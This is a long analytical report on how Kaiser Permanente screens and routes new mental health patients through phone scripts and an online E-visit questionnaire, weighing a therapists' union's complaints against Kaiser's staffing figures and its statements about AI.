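In January 2024 Kaiser set up a phone line called One Mental Health for its Northern California members. When new patients call their local clinic for mental health care, the call goes through this line to a telephone service representative, who works from home. The representative reads questions from a script and enters the answers in the patient's medical record. According to NUHW's July 2025 complaint, patients are asked one to four questions, depending on their answers.

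Under the adult script, patients are first asked about thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days". The script also covers anxiety and depression, and patients who mention either are asked further questions from the PHQ-9 about the past two weeks. One version includes a question about hearing voices that tell the patient to hurt someone. Parents calling about a child are asked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, harm to others and abuse.

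By the union's account, the answers can lead to:

- **The Regional Triage Center.** The representative immediately transfers patients who report thoughts of harming themselves or others to a licensed therapist.
- **An urgent appointment within 48 hours.** Representatives can book these for patients who seem at risk but not in crisis.
- **An ordinary first appointment.** The patient sees a Kaiser therapist online or at a local clinic within 10 business days.
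- **An outside company or a short program.** Patients with mild to moderate symptoms can go to companies such as AbleTo, Grow Therapy and Two Chairs, or to ADAPT, Kaiser's own brief treatment for depression and anxiety.
- **Other services.** These include addiction medicine and health education classes.

Therapists told the union that no licensed clinician reviews these decisions.

The transfer rule is cautious and leaves little to the representative's judgment, since any "yes" should bring in a therapist. But it depends on the patient saying yes to one question that covers only five days. Therapists say no research supports the five-day limit, and the children's script uses a two-week limit for self-harm. An adult who attempted suicide 10 days earlier could truthfully say no, and NUHW reports a case much like this.

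Urgent appointments are less clear-cut. NUHW's evidence includes a message in which Mary Pacheco, a manager in Kaiser's Oakland psychiatry department, told staff that representatives could book an urgent appointment if patients said they felt worse or asked for one. The patient is then largely deciding what is urgent, which makes the representative's role sound more clerical than the union suggests. It also means no clinician has checked whether the patient can safely wait two days.

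Sorting patients by severity is harder to describe as clerical, because someone has to decide that a patient's symptoms are "mild to moderate" before sending the patient to ADAPT or an outside company. A representative who asks no more than four questions can't calculate a full PHQ-9 score, which requires nine, so the decision must depend on a much rougher assessment.

Kaiser has consistently denied that the representatives do triage. Spokesperson Kathleen Campini Chambers said in *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks to direct mental health care* (Anderson, 2025) that appointment clerks do not assess patients or make clinical determinations, and that their questions only help match each patient with "the most suitable and efficient type of appointment". But choosing the most suitable type of appointment based on a patient's symptoms is a large part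 of triage. Kaiser's best argument is probably that the representatives don't choose, because clinicians have decided in advance where each answer should lead, though in that case no clinician has made a decision about the particular patient on the phone.

The union says these calls usually last less than three minutes. Fred Seavey, its research director, told Anderson that Kaiser instructs clerks in Southern California to finish within two and a half minutes. Kaiser said it had no time limit and tracked the average only to plan staffing. It later gave a similar answer about its advice nurses. A script with one to four questions would probably keep calls short even without a limit.

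NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged* contrasts this with physical illness, for which members can call an advice nurse. The union wants a patient with depression to be able to speak first to somebody trained to judge how serious it is. Kaiser's answer, that clinicians don't make appointments in any of its services, doesn't address this request, because the union isn't asking for therapists to do the booking.

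### The separate system in Southern California

At Kaiser's Southern California call center, a clerk enters a patient's answers into a program from Lucet, a behavioral health technology company. The program scores how serious the case is and then guides the clerk's booking, according to a complaint by NUHW (2025). A Kaiser slide in the complaint describes "built in logic and algorithm" that "prompts call center agent to book with the appropriate provider". The Northern California scripts do not seem to use software in this way.

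Romeo's article, which was mostly about Northern California, later repeated the slide's words as a description of Kaiser's intake system in general. For Northern California, NUHW mentions Lucet only as the online questionnaire that patients complete before their first appointment. The "algorithm" in the northern phone calls may just be the branching script.

The southern program's suggestions are not final either. In training slides from November 2024, Kaiser tells clerks how to book patients who refuse the screening, and what to record when the program suggests ADAPT or an outside company but the patient asks to stay with Kaiser's own therapists. New patients may not know they can refuse, though.

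Kaiser told Anderson that its screening tool used neither AI nor large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Lucet said it did not use generative AI or large language models for clinical decisions. Lucet's answer is narrower because it would allow for older kinds of machine learning.

### The E-visit step by step

Kaiser introduced the E-visit for anxiety and depression in Northern California in late 2023, shortly before the new phone line. Screenshots in NUHW's July 2026 complaint show that a patient logs in to Kaiser's website, opens the E-visit tab and selects "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms.

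Kaiser warns on the first page that the E-visit is only for non-urgent concerns. It tells patients to call 911 or go to a hospital in an emergency, and to call their local mental health clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme mood changes or symptoms of psychosis. The union points out that people with psychosis may not recognize their symptoms. Kaiser also warns that "treatment decisions are based on your answers" and that inaccurate answers can be harmful. To continue, patients must confirm that they live in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist.

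They then answer up to 15 questions about how often they have had particular problems in the past two weeks. The choices are "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day". The first page has four questions, about lack of interest, feeling down, feeling nervous and being unable to control worry. The second has six on other symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, and the third has five on other symptoms of anxiety, such as restlessness and irritability. A recommendation appears within seconds.

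Patients who report few symptoms on the first page don't see the other two. This probably explains why the app that Jess Metzinger showed KTVU on the day of the strike had only four questions. Stopping early is a common way to shorten screening. *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality in a Primary Health Care System* describes a similar arrangement in 33 Stanford-affiliated clinics, where patients without a diagnosis of depression started with two questions and continued to all nine if necessary. But someone who mainly notices exhaustion and sleeplessness, and doesn't think of them as feeling down, may never reach the questions about sleep and energy.

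At the start of its July 2026 complaint, the union says that Kaiser "requires" patients to complete the E-visit. This is wrong, or at least badly worded, because the union also describes the phone route in the complaint. Neither side appears to have published how many patients use each route.

### How the answers become a score

The GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, scores each answer the same way as the PHQ-9, from 0 points for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The maximum total is 27 on the PHQ-9's nine depression questions and 21 on the GAD-7's seven anxiety questions. Scores called cut points divide the totals into categories.

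| Severity | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | Not used |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

Suppose a patient sleeps badly nearly every day (3 points), feels tired and has little interest in things more than half the days (2 points each), and feels down and feels like a failure on several days (1 point each). If the patient answers "not at all" to the other depression questions, the total is 9, which counts as mild. Feeling down on more than half the days instead of several would raise the total to 10, which counts as moderate, though the patient's life might hardly be different.

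The total also doesn't show which symptoms produced it. Someone who sleeps badly, feels tired and eats poorly nearly every day, but has no other symptoms, also scores 9. That person might have depression, a physical illness or a new baby. A clinician would ask about the cause, but a scoring rule treats that person the same as anyone else who scores 9.

NUHW says that guidelines don't recommend using cutoff scores alone to choose a patient's treatment. Cutoffs are still useful for deciding who needs a closer look, and other health services use them this way. In one program, a mental health nurse practitioner assessed heart failure patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, while patients who scored lower got no extra mental health care, according to *Development of Virtual Mental Health Stepped Care Service for a Heart Failure Remote Management Program*. A cancer hospital in England used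 scores to assign patients in early drug trials to different levels of support, but a clinician also reviewed their answers, according to *Psychological Screening and Support for Patients Enrolled in Early‐Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*.

Kaiser is not unusual in offering apps and classes to people with very low scores, but it is more unusual in giving people with high scores a choice of links without a clinician first looking at their answers.

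### The union's four test runs

The July 2026 complaint includes four completed E-visits from April to June, each with a different level of symptoms.

| Date in 2026 | Depression score | Anxiety score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, or no appointment |
| June 1 | 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, or no appointment |
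| June 5 | 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, therapy with Kaiser, or no appointment |
| June 8 | 1 (minimal), first page only | 1 (minimal), first page only | Stress management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |

These E-visits were almost certainly tests with answers chosen in advance, although the complaint says Kaiser members completed them. The June 5 scores are the highest possible on Kaiser's eight depression questions and seven anxiety questions, so somebody answered "nearly every day" to all 15. Choosing the answers is a sensible way to test a questionnaire, but it means none of the four runs shows what happened to a real patient.

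The June 5 result is the most troubling because, even with the highest possible scores, the recommendation did not mention an urgent appointment or how soon the patient should see someone. The patient could book with Two Chairs or Kaiser, or decline. A high score is not necessarily an emergency, and Kaiser had already told patients with urgent problems to call. But a triage therapist who heard that someone had every symptom nearly every day would surely have asked whether that person was safe.

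The moderate result, a depression score of 14, is one point below moderately severe, yet the only treatment offered was Meru Health. Romeo describes Meru as a 12-week program of short videos and activities in an app, plus up to four telehealth sessions with a licensed therapist. That may suit many people with moderate symptoms, but patients who read "virtual therapy services with a mental health therapist" on the screen might expect more than four sessions.

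The tests give less support to the union's argument about cut points. NUHW complains that one point can move a patient from mild to moderate, but the tests with mild and moderate scores produced the same recommendation. The patient with 9 or 10 points in the example above would probably have received it too. The options changed somewhere between minimal and mild scores, and again between moderate scores and the maximum, but the union didn't test enough scores to find where.

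NUHW also says that Kaiser "denied therapy" to the patient with minimal scores. That is an exaggeration, since the patient could still contact the local clinic. But in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), Marcucci-Morris said that people with depression commonly play down their symptoms. Ending their screening early and directing them to self-care apps could delay treatment.

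The union ran only four tests, though fifteen questions with four possible answers each allow more than a billion combinations. It tried no case with severe depression but little anxiety, or the reverse. It ran the tests after the strike, while preparing a complaint against Kaiser, and chose what to publish. Still, the screenshots have timestamps, and Kaiser could easily repeat the tests and doesn't appear to have disputed the results.

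The tests show what the patient sees and how quickly, but not the program's code or what happens later. The union didn't report following the booking links, so it is unclear how soon the patient with the highest scores could have had an appointment. Kaiser saves the answers in the patient's medical record, where a clinician might see them and call. NUHW says it has no evidence that anyone does, but a test that ends at the recommendation screen couldn't detect a later call.

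### The question Kaiser left out

Kaiser's E-visit includes the first eight questions of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire but omits the ninth, which asks how often patients have thought that they would be better off dead or of hurting themselves. The highest possible score is therefore 24 instead of 27.

NUHW's criticism that Kaiser departs from the validated questionnaire and its scoring is weak as a point about measuring depression. Researchers have validated an eight-question version, the PHQ-8, which leaves out the same question and uses the same cut points. Kaiser's eight questions match it almost word for word. The PHQ-8 identifies depression about as well as the full version, because few people report suicidal thoughts without also reporting several other symptoms.

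But the PHQ-8 does not screen for suicide risk. Researchers often use it in surveys where nobody could respond if someone reported suicidal thoughts. Kaiser has less reason to leave out a question about them, since it is responsible for the patient's care and already has a triage center for such cases. Kaiser may have wanted anyone with suicidal thoughts to phone instead of filling out a form, which would fit the warning on the first page. That approach works only if patients read the warning, recognize that it applies to them, and call.

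The phone script is safer than the E-visit on this point, but software can include the question too. In the Stanford program, patients who gave high-risk answers immediately saw an automatic message with crisis resources, and their clinicians received an alert. Kaiser could add the ninth question to the E-visit and offer anyone who reports such thoughts an immediate transfer to the Regional Triage Center, much as its telephone representatives already do.

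The screenshots also contradict an earlier account published by the union. In March 2026, Carolyn Staehle, the San Francisco therapist, said that the online questionnaires determined who needed an urgent appointment and assessed whether patients "may be a threat to themselves", according to NUHW. The questionnaire in the July screenshots does neither. The two criticisms can't both be right about the same version, but Kaiser may have changed the questionnaire in between, or Staehle may have meant a different one.

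### Kaiser's account of the E-visit

Kaiser said in response to the complaint that the E-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity". Spokesperson Lena Howland told CalMatters that licensed professionals still made clinical decisions, but gave no further details about the technology.

Kaiser also said that patients see a phone number on every screen and can call "at any time to talk to a live person", KQED reported. This is a safeguard for patients who get stuck or don't like the recommendation, but Kaiser did not say that this person would be a clinician. If the number leads to the usual mental health line, patients will probably speak first to a telephone service representative, and will reach a therapist only if their answers to another set of scripted questions qualify them.

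Kaiser also said that therapists and NUHW representatives had contributed to the E-visit's development, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*. It did not say when they contributed or what they recommended. They may have contributed through the joint committee on intake that the 2022 contract created. That would weaken the union's claim that Kaiser acted alone, though they could have helped design the questionnaire without agreeing to let it replace a conversation with a therapist.

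The most important dispute is over whether a clinician reads the patient's answers. *Simple online e-visits growing in use among Kaiser Permanente patients*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, said a health care professional reviews the answers and the patient gets a reply by secure message within four hours. NUHW received instant recommendations in its tests and concluded from them that Kaiser's description was false.

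A more innocent explanation is that mental health e-visits work differently from some others. The article was about e-visits in general, which Kaiser offers for about 30 health concerns, and the study behind it covered urinary infections, seasonal allergies, acne and travel advice. Many of those require a clinician because the patient needs a prescription. During the pandemic, Kaiser said that e-visits gave self-care advice immediately and that a clinician sent any prescription later, usually within two to four hours. The mental health version may stop after the immediate advice. If so, the article was misleading about mental health, but not necessarily about e-visits in general.

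This explanation still doesn't help Kaiser much, because it would mean no professional reviews the mental health answers before the patient gets a recommendation. Kaiser could have answered the complaint by saying that a clinician checks high scores within a few hours, but neither of its statements seems to have included this.

The study provides no evidence that the mental health E-visit works, because the e-visits it covered were meant to resolve the problem, whereas the mental health E-visit mainly tells people where to go next. In the study, few patients needed follow-up care within a week, ranging from 0.1 percent for travel advice to 6.5 percent for allergies. Kristine Lee, an executive at Kaiser's Northern California medical group, said in the same article that an e-visit should not add another contact "without resolving their concern". A useful study of the mental health version would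 check whether patients booked the recommended care and how many had to change to something else, but Kaiser doesn't appear to have published one.

### AI, a scoring rule or a script

Kaiser's telephone representatives in Northern California screen patients by following a script. They could follow it from a sheet of paper, and the photographs show no sign that software analyzes what callers say. The script is an algorithm in the broad sense of a fixed procedure, but it is not AI.

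The e-visit probably uses a scoring rule. Its questions come from two standard questionnaires that anyone can score by hand, and people with few symptoms leave after the first page. The recommendations are short standard texts that vary with severity. A programmer could reproduce all four of the union's results with a few lines of code. Kaiser's researchers refer to e-visit "questionnaires and algorithms" that staff update as medical guidelines change, which sounds more like rules that people write than a system that learns from data.

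The tests can't rule out machine learning, because a model trained on earlier patients could have given the same four recommendations. A stronger test would be to enter many sets of answers with the same totals but different symptoms. If the recommendations always followed the totals, a scoring rule would be by far the simplest explanation. Kaiser could settle the question more easily by publishing the rule.

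In 2025 Kaiser told Anderson that its phone screening tool did not use AI. About the E-visit, it has said only that the tool does not use AI for diagnosis, clinical decisions or medical necessity. The E-visit could still use AI to produce a recommendation if Kaiser doesn't consider that a clinical decision. More likely, a public relations office was reusing approved language.

California law gives the union little support for calling the E-visit AI. A state law on how health plans use software defines AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Adding up points and looking up the result is hard to describe as inference, because somebody has already decided what result each score gives. But its restrictions cover an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so whether Kaiser complied with the law doesn't depend on whether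 the E-visit is AI.

The union's president, Sophia Mendoza, told Becker's Behavioral Health that "whether or not it technically employs AI", the E-visit used algorithms to replace therapists' judgment. This claim is easier to defend than the union's earlier label for the tool, but less dramatic, since scoring rules for depression long predate the current worry about AI.

Kaiser told NPR in April 2026 that it was evaluating, but not using, software from Limbic to help members get care. Limbic is a British company whose AI assistants do intake for large health systems. If Kaiser adopts the intake assistant, new patients' first conversation could be with what people ordinarily call AI.

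## Therapists' reports, the union's survey and Kaiser's staffing figures

The phone scripts and E-visit screenshots show how Kaiser screens new patients, but not how often it sends them to the wrong place. The union bases its claims of mistakes mostly on reports from therapists, who meet patients a week or two after the screening. Kaiser cites mostly its hiring and spending as evidence that it isn't replacing those therapists.

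### More than 70 examples from 2025

In its July 2025 complaint, NUHW told regulators that therapists had reported over 70 examples since January in which telephone triage led to "negative care outcomes". The union called these a snapshot of something that happened every day. It described only one example individually and grouped the others by type of problem, without saying how many were of each type.

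That case reached the union on an "objection to assignment" form, which members use to report to management conditions they consider unsafe for staff or patients. The union did not explain how it gathered the other examples or whether anyone checked them against patients' records.

A therapist in adult psychiatry submitted the form on March 13, 2025, about a first appointment the day before. The patient, a new Kaiser member, told the therapist that she had attempted suicide about a month earlier and had called Kaiser a week after the attempt. Kaiser gave her an ordinary first appointment a couple of weeks later. The therapist found that she had active suicidal thoughts and, within minutes, placed her on an involuntary 72-hour psychiatric hold. An ambulance took her to an emergency room, and a hospital admitted her the same day.

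In a later interview with the union, the therapist said that the telephone service representative had asked the patient about thoughts of self-harm in the past five days. The patient reportedly said no, so the representative did not transfer her to a licensed clinician. The patient had taken the overdose more than five days before the call. The form mentions neither the question nor her answer, but representatives record patients' answers, so Kaiser could easily check the story. It doesn't appear to have disputed it.

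If the account is right, this one case shows that the five-day question can miss a very recent suicide attempt. It is weaker evidence that only therapists should ask the screening questions. A therapist would probably have asked about past attempts, but Kaiser could add that question to the script. Some patients hide suicidal thoughts from therapists too.

The complaint describes the other problems only in general terms:

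- Representatives missed addictions and booked ordinary therapy appointments. Patients then waited up to 10 business days to see a therapist, who referred them to addiction medicine, where they had to wait again.
- They sent people with severe symptoms to outside companies, which sent them back to Kaiser.
- Therapists doing first appointments saw an "unprecedented number" of people who needed specialty care, for example for eating disorders, psychosis or cognitive disorders.
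- Some callers thought the "Mental Health Representative" on the phone was a therapist and described past abuse at length to someone with no training in how to respond.

A misdirected patient may also owe a copayment and lose time at work for an appointment that didn't help.

The 70 examples give little indication of how common such mistakes are. The union says Kaiser screens thousands of patients by phone each week. Even at 2,000 a week, there would have been about 56,000 calls between January and mid-July, or one reported bad outcome for every 800 calls. The real rate could be many times higher, because therapists report only the mistakes they discover and have time to write up. They won't learn about a bad referral if the patient gives up before seeing a therapist.

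The 70 examples also have no baseline. The licensed triage clinicians must have misjudged some patients too, but nobody seems to have collected their mistakes before 2024. The union started counting while it was already fighting the new system, and it probably encouraged members to send in examples. The reports are therefore good evidence that the mistakes happen and that many therapists are worried, but they can't show that triage got worse.

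### Sicker patients in ordinary appointments

Brittany Beard, a Bay Area therapist, said in NUHW's announcement of the complaint that she and her colleagues were seeing more people with severe conditions "who should have gotten more immediate care". A year later Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the former triage clinician in Oakland, told CalMatters that she usually saw patients about two weeks after their screening and that their symptoms had become significantly more serious. She blamed "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator" for deciding that they could wait.

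Her list of possible culprits shows that a therapist who meets a patient after too long a wait may not know which part of the system caused the delay. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a Kaiser chronic-pain program, has the same difficulty. She told Romeo that when she refers patients with intense depression or delusions to psychiatry, some never hear back and others end up in group classes. She attributed this to AI-powered triage, but she also spoke of "whatever their filtering system is". Because she makes these referrals from inside Kaiser, they may not go through the E-visit or the phone script.

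Marcucci-Morris's patients could also seem sicker because people with milder symptoms are being sent elsewhere. In the union's tests, the E-visit sent the mild and moderate cases to Meru Health, and telephone representatives can send similar patients to other companies. That would leave Kaiser's own therapists with sicker patients on average, even if Kaiser has sorted everyone correctly. She also did triage herself until May 2025, so she may have had few similar patients before then to compare them with. None of this explains why someone who needs a hospital would turn up at a routine appointment.

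Harimandir Khalsa, who still does triage in Walnut Creek, comes closest to giving a rate. She told Romeo that as many as a third of her almost two dozen calls on a typical day are with people who have struggled to get the right care, which is up to seven or eight people a day at one clinic. She said delays sometimes lasted weeks and that the new system had missed self-harm and earlier suicide attempts. But her callers aren't typical patients, because representatives now take most first calls and more of the people who reach her will already have had something go wrong.

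Khalsa and Marcucci-Morris both say they spend more time on "service recovery", or calming patients who are angry about being sent to the wrong place. Kaiser may overlook this extra work when it moves screening to cheaper staff or software. Marcucci-Morris also says that patients used to get a call after their doctor referred them, but now have to arrange care themselves. People with depression often lack the motivation to do so.

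Therapists have also complained of the opposite mistake. Carolyn Staehle said that people who were not in crisis were sent to her crisis team. This is predictable when representatives can book an urgent appointment for anyone who asks. Any cautious system produces some false alarms, but each one can take an appointment from a patient who needs it more. Imprecise screening alone could give urgent appointments to too many patients with mild cases and too few with severe ones.

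These accounts are less independent than they might seem from the number of news stories. Marcucci-Morris, who is on the union's bargaining committee, appears in most of the stories, and Khalsa appears in several. Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article, disclosed that NUHW and CNA support it financially. The therapists still know things that outsiders don't, and they agree with one another about the kinds of mistakes. Kaiser could answer them with data, but its spokesperson Kathleen Chambers instead told Romeo that licensed clinicians make the decisions on assessment, triage and treatment.

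Romeo heard similar complaints about Rogers Behavioral Health, a mental health provider based in Wisconsin whose intake software is definitely AI. Rogers uses an intake chatbot and voice agent from Limbic, whose software Kaiser was evaluating. Erin Quinlan, a behavioral specialist at Rogers, estimated that at least one person in a typical group class of eight or more should not have been in it. She also said Rogers had placed a patient at very severe risk of suicide in the least intensive care in her building. Rogers says that only its licensed clinicians decide where patients go. Like the Kaiser therapists, Quinlan gave no figures from before the change. Workers at another Rogers facility in Wisconsin voted in April 2026 to join NUHW.

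### Surveys

A survey can be better evidence than collected examples because it also reaches therapists with no complaints. Three days after the strike, the Guardian reported on a 2025 survey in which the union asked Kaiser's Northern California therapists whether AI or other technology they feared was already in use.

Answers to that question are hard to interpret. By 2025 Kaiser had introduced both the E-visit and software that records appointments, and a therapist could have had either in mind. A therapist who says AI is in use may only mean that software drafts a colleague's notes, which is very different from losing work to it. Therapists also can't see what technology the E-visit runs on. The survey is useful evidence of what therapists think is happening, but much weaker evidence of what Kaiser's software does.

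Fear of AI is common among therapists elsewhere. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* that 38 percent of the 1,742 licensed psychologists surveyed by the American Psychological Association in 2025 worried about losing their jobs to AI. The share who had never used AI at work fell from 71 to 44 percent in a year. Kaiser's therapists would probably have been anxious about AI even if Kaiser had not changed triage, but losing triage work gave them a more concrete reason than most psychologists have.

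NUHW's *Kaiser is still making Hawaii patients wait far too long* (2026) reports that 57 percent of respondents to a survey in Hawaii knew of patients whom Kaiser had referred to an outside provider and who were not getting timely treatment. The figure does not show how many patients were affected, because several therapists could have been thinking of the same patient.

Kaiser has also surveyed its members. A consulting firm sent questionnaires to 380,000 current and former members about how they found mental health care and received just over 6,000 answers, according to Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026), a required filing with the state regulator. The response rate was less than 2 percent, so those who answered may be quite unlike those who didn't. Kaiser said the findings led to improvements, but its summary doesn't compare patients who talked to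 a therapist first with those who didn't.

### Kaiser's hiring and spending

In its March 16 message, Kaiser Permanente said that it had 25 percent more licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California than five years earlier, had doubled its mental health workforce in 10 years, and had never carried out a reduction in force among these clinicians in the region. It also said that more than 400 people a year enrolled in its training programs.

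The union's own numbers make the doubling Kaiser claims believable. About 2,600 psychologists, therapists and social workers across California were due to strike in 2015, and NUHW now represents more than 4,700 mental health workers at Kaiser in the state. The two groups may not match exactly, but the increase is about 80 percent.

The timing of the recent growth helps Kaiser less, because more than half of it may have come before Kaiser changed its triage system in late 2023 and early 2024. If the 2,400 therapists in 2026 are 25 percent more than in 2021, there were about 1,920 in 2021. The turnover figures from the 2022 negotiations, 377 departures at a rate of 17 percent, imply about 2,200 by the middle of that year. This is a rough estimate, because Kaiser may count some clinicians whom the union doesn't represent. But a five-year total doesn't show how much Kaiser hired after the change,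 which is the period the union is worried about.

NUHW says Kaiser also has far more clinicians per member in Northern California, with one for every 1,916 members, than in Hawaii, with one for every 5,500. The union probably got the Northern California figure by dividing the region's membership by the 2,400 therapists it represents there, since Newsday gives an estimate of 4.6 million patients, and dividing that by 2,400 gives almost exactly 1,916. In 2024 the union put the figure at one for every 2,000. The difference is small enough to be rounding, so the number of therapists has perhaps only kept up with membership since then, while Kaiser says demand for mental health care is growing rapidly.

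The claim that there has been no reduction in force covers only formal layoffs. An employer can also shrink a team by moving people to other duties or by not replacing those who leave, and with turnover of 17 percent a year, leaving jobs unfilled would soon make the team smaller.

Kaiser's spending figure is the least informative. Kaiser Permanente (2026) said in June that it had invested more than $2 billion since 2020 "to expand mental health facilities, hire and train clinicians, and grow our provider network". The total includes buildings and outside companies as well as Kaiser's own therapists, and Kaiser did not say how much went to each. Kaiser Permanente (2023) put the extra investment since 2020 at $1.1 billion, and in September 2025 Kaiser Permanente (2025) still gave it as more than $1 billion. Kaiser is unlikely to have spent another billion in the next nine months, so it had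 probably either been repeating an old figure or begun to include more kinds of spending.

Kaiser's investment of $2 billion over about six years is roughly $330 million a year. KQED reported that Kaiser's net income in 2025 was $9.3 billion. The investment is still large, and a company that wanted to get rid of its therapists would have little reason to pay for training hundreds more each year. Kaiser's figures are fairly strong evidence against a plan to replace therapists in general, at least so far, but they don't show who does triage.

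### The triage team at Walnut Creek

The Walnut Creek triage team had nine people when Khalsa joined it in about mid-2023. By April 2026 it had three, she told NPR, and telephone service representatives were doing the jobs of the others. Walnut Creek seems to be the only clinic with published figures like these, though the union says Kaiser had triage teams in many parts of Northern California.

This doesn't contradict Kaiser's claim about layoffs. Kaiser moved Marcucci-Morris from triage to other work, and it may have done the same with triage clinicians at Walnut Creek. At the 2022 turnover rate, a team of nine would have fallen to about five in three years if Kaiser had replaced nobody who left, so ordinary departures could explain much of the decline but probably not all of it. Some of the triage clinicians may also have joined the Regional Triage Center, where licensed therapists work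 remotely. In that case, Kaiser would have centralized part of the work instead of taking it away from therapists.

Still, the team lost two thirds of its members while Kaiser's total number of therapists grew, which is the clearest sign of replacement in the staffing evidence. It points mainly to replacement by lower-paid people. Khalsa named the telephone representatives as the replacements when she spoke to NPR. Romeo wrote that some of the team's work had shifted to automated tools, but did not say how much. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care.

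At the March rally, a psychologist who gave only his first name, Alan, said therapists were fighting for their "right to exist", according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. That is a fear about the future, since the triage clinicians whose stories are public kept their jobs at Kaiser even when they lost their triage work.

### The growth of outside therapy companies

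Kaiser has added far more outside mental health providers than employees. In its April 2026 report to the regulator, it said it had added over 17,400 providers to its network since 2022 by contracting with thousands and "hiring hundreds". Even if "hundreds" means 999, about 94 percent of those added are not Kaiser employees. The pace also increased, with nearly 8,100 added by the summer of 2024 and another 9,300 after that.

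Kaiser Permanente's *Update on mental health program progress* (2025) puts the whole network at nearly 35,000 licensed professionals. NUHW's 4,700 members in California would be about 13 percent of them. Kaiser has said that outside providers see about half of its patients. If these figures describe the same network, an employed therapist treats roughly six times as many Kaiser patients as an outside one. Many outside therapists probably take a few Kaiser patients as well as other insurers' patients. The 17,400 therefore greatly overstates how much care Kaiser has added, but Kaiser's own therapists have still lost, or never had, about half of its patients, which is a large share.

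One of the outside companies, Little Otter, treats children online. NUHW says outside therapists have lower pay and poorer benefits, and can't easily communicate with the rest of a patient's care team at Kaiser. The union has an interest in making this argument because it doesn't represent those therapists. But poor communication is a reasonable worry at a company whose main selling point is that its doctors and therapists work together.

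Kaiser says it needs outside therapists because there is a shortage. But it has signed up thousands of them, which suggests that part of the shortage is of therapists willing to work as Kaiser employees. Patients benefit from outside referrals if they get an appointment sooner. In Northern California, though, Kaiser directly books only about 60 percent of its referrals to outside providers, compared with over 98 percent in Southern California. The other northern patients presumably have to contact the provider themselves, and some will give up.

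Outside therapists are people, so this is not replacement by AI in the ordinary sense. But the E-visit software directs patients to these companies. In the union's four tests, it offered therapy with Kaiser's own staff only to the patient with the highest possible scores. If most E-visits end this way, the software helps determine how much work Kaiser's therapists get, even though it doesn't provide treatment.

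### The data that would settle it

Finding out who does triage now would require monthly counts, going back to 2023, of how many new patients first deal with a therapist, a telephone representative or the E-visit. Kaiser must have these numbers from its phone and web systems. It could also publish how many hours licensed clinicians spend on triage at each clinic and in the Regional Triage Center, which would show whether Walnut Creek is typical and whether the work moved to other therapists or away from therapists altogether.

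It is harder to establish whether patients are worse off, and Kaiser's usual measure, how quickly patients get appointments, doesn't help. Kaiser told the regulator that it met or exceeded the state's requirements for timely appointments from December 2024 to December 2025. But the time limit depends on how urgent Kaiser thinks the patient's need is. If a representative wrongly classes a suicidal patient as non-urgent, Kaiser meets the limit by seeing the patient within 10 business days. Kaiser may well count the patient in the March 2025 case as seen on time.

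A better measure would be the share of new patients who went to an emergency room, attempted suicide, or had to move to more urgent or specialized care within a month or two of first asking for help. Researchers could compare the rates before and after January 2024. They would have to count everyone who asked for help, including people the E-visit sent to an app, because changes in which patients reach Kaiser's therapists would otherwise distort the result. They would also have to account for other changes, such as the growth of the outside network.

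An experiment would be more convincing. Kaiser could have licensed clinicians call a random sample of patients soon after their phone screening or E-visit, without telling the clinicians the result, and count how often the clinicians would have chosen a different kind of care. A few hundred calls would give a rough error rate, though measuring rare errors, such as a missed suicide attempt, would take many more. Kaiser could compare that rate with how often two clinicians disagree about the same patient, since therapists' judgment isn't perfect either.

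Kaiser already collects some of the data needed. It audited more than 50,000 treatment plans between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and it reviews mental health complaints daily on a dashboard that sorts them by medical center and type. In April 2026 it was still developing a report on "connection rates", which should show how many patients referred to outside providers reach one. The union could also help by reporting how many of its 70 examples involved each kind of mistake and letting an independent reviewer check them against the records.

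## Recording tools, therapy chatbots and what trials have found

Kaiser's clearest use of AI in mental health care is Abridge, a recording tool made by a Silicon Valley startup. It drafts therapists' notes using generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots. Unlike with the E-visit, nobody disputes that this is AI. In 2024 Kaiser announced it was introducing the tool at its hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Daniel Yang, Kaiser's vice president for AI, called this the largest deployment of generative AI in clinical medicine in the country, Proof News reported.

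Abridge does part of the work of writing clinical notes. It doesn't recommend treatment, and the therapist still conducts the therapy. Kaiser Permanente (2024) said that the tool requires the patient's consent and that clinicians review the notes before adding them to the medical record. Objections are mostly about what happens to the recordings and what Kaiser will do with the time the tool saves.

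### Whether therapists and patients can refuse

Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe told Proof News that the tool is optional for both clinicians and patients. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker on the union's bargaining committee, has never used it. But KQED reported that Kaiser declined the union's request for a contract clause keeping recording tools optional, or at least "not mandatory".

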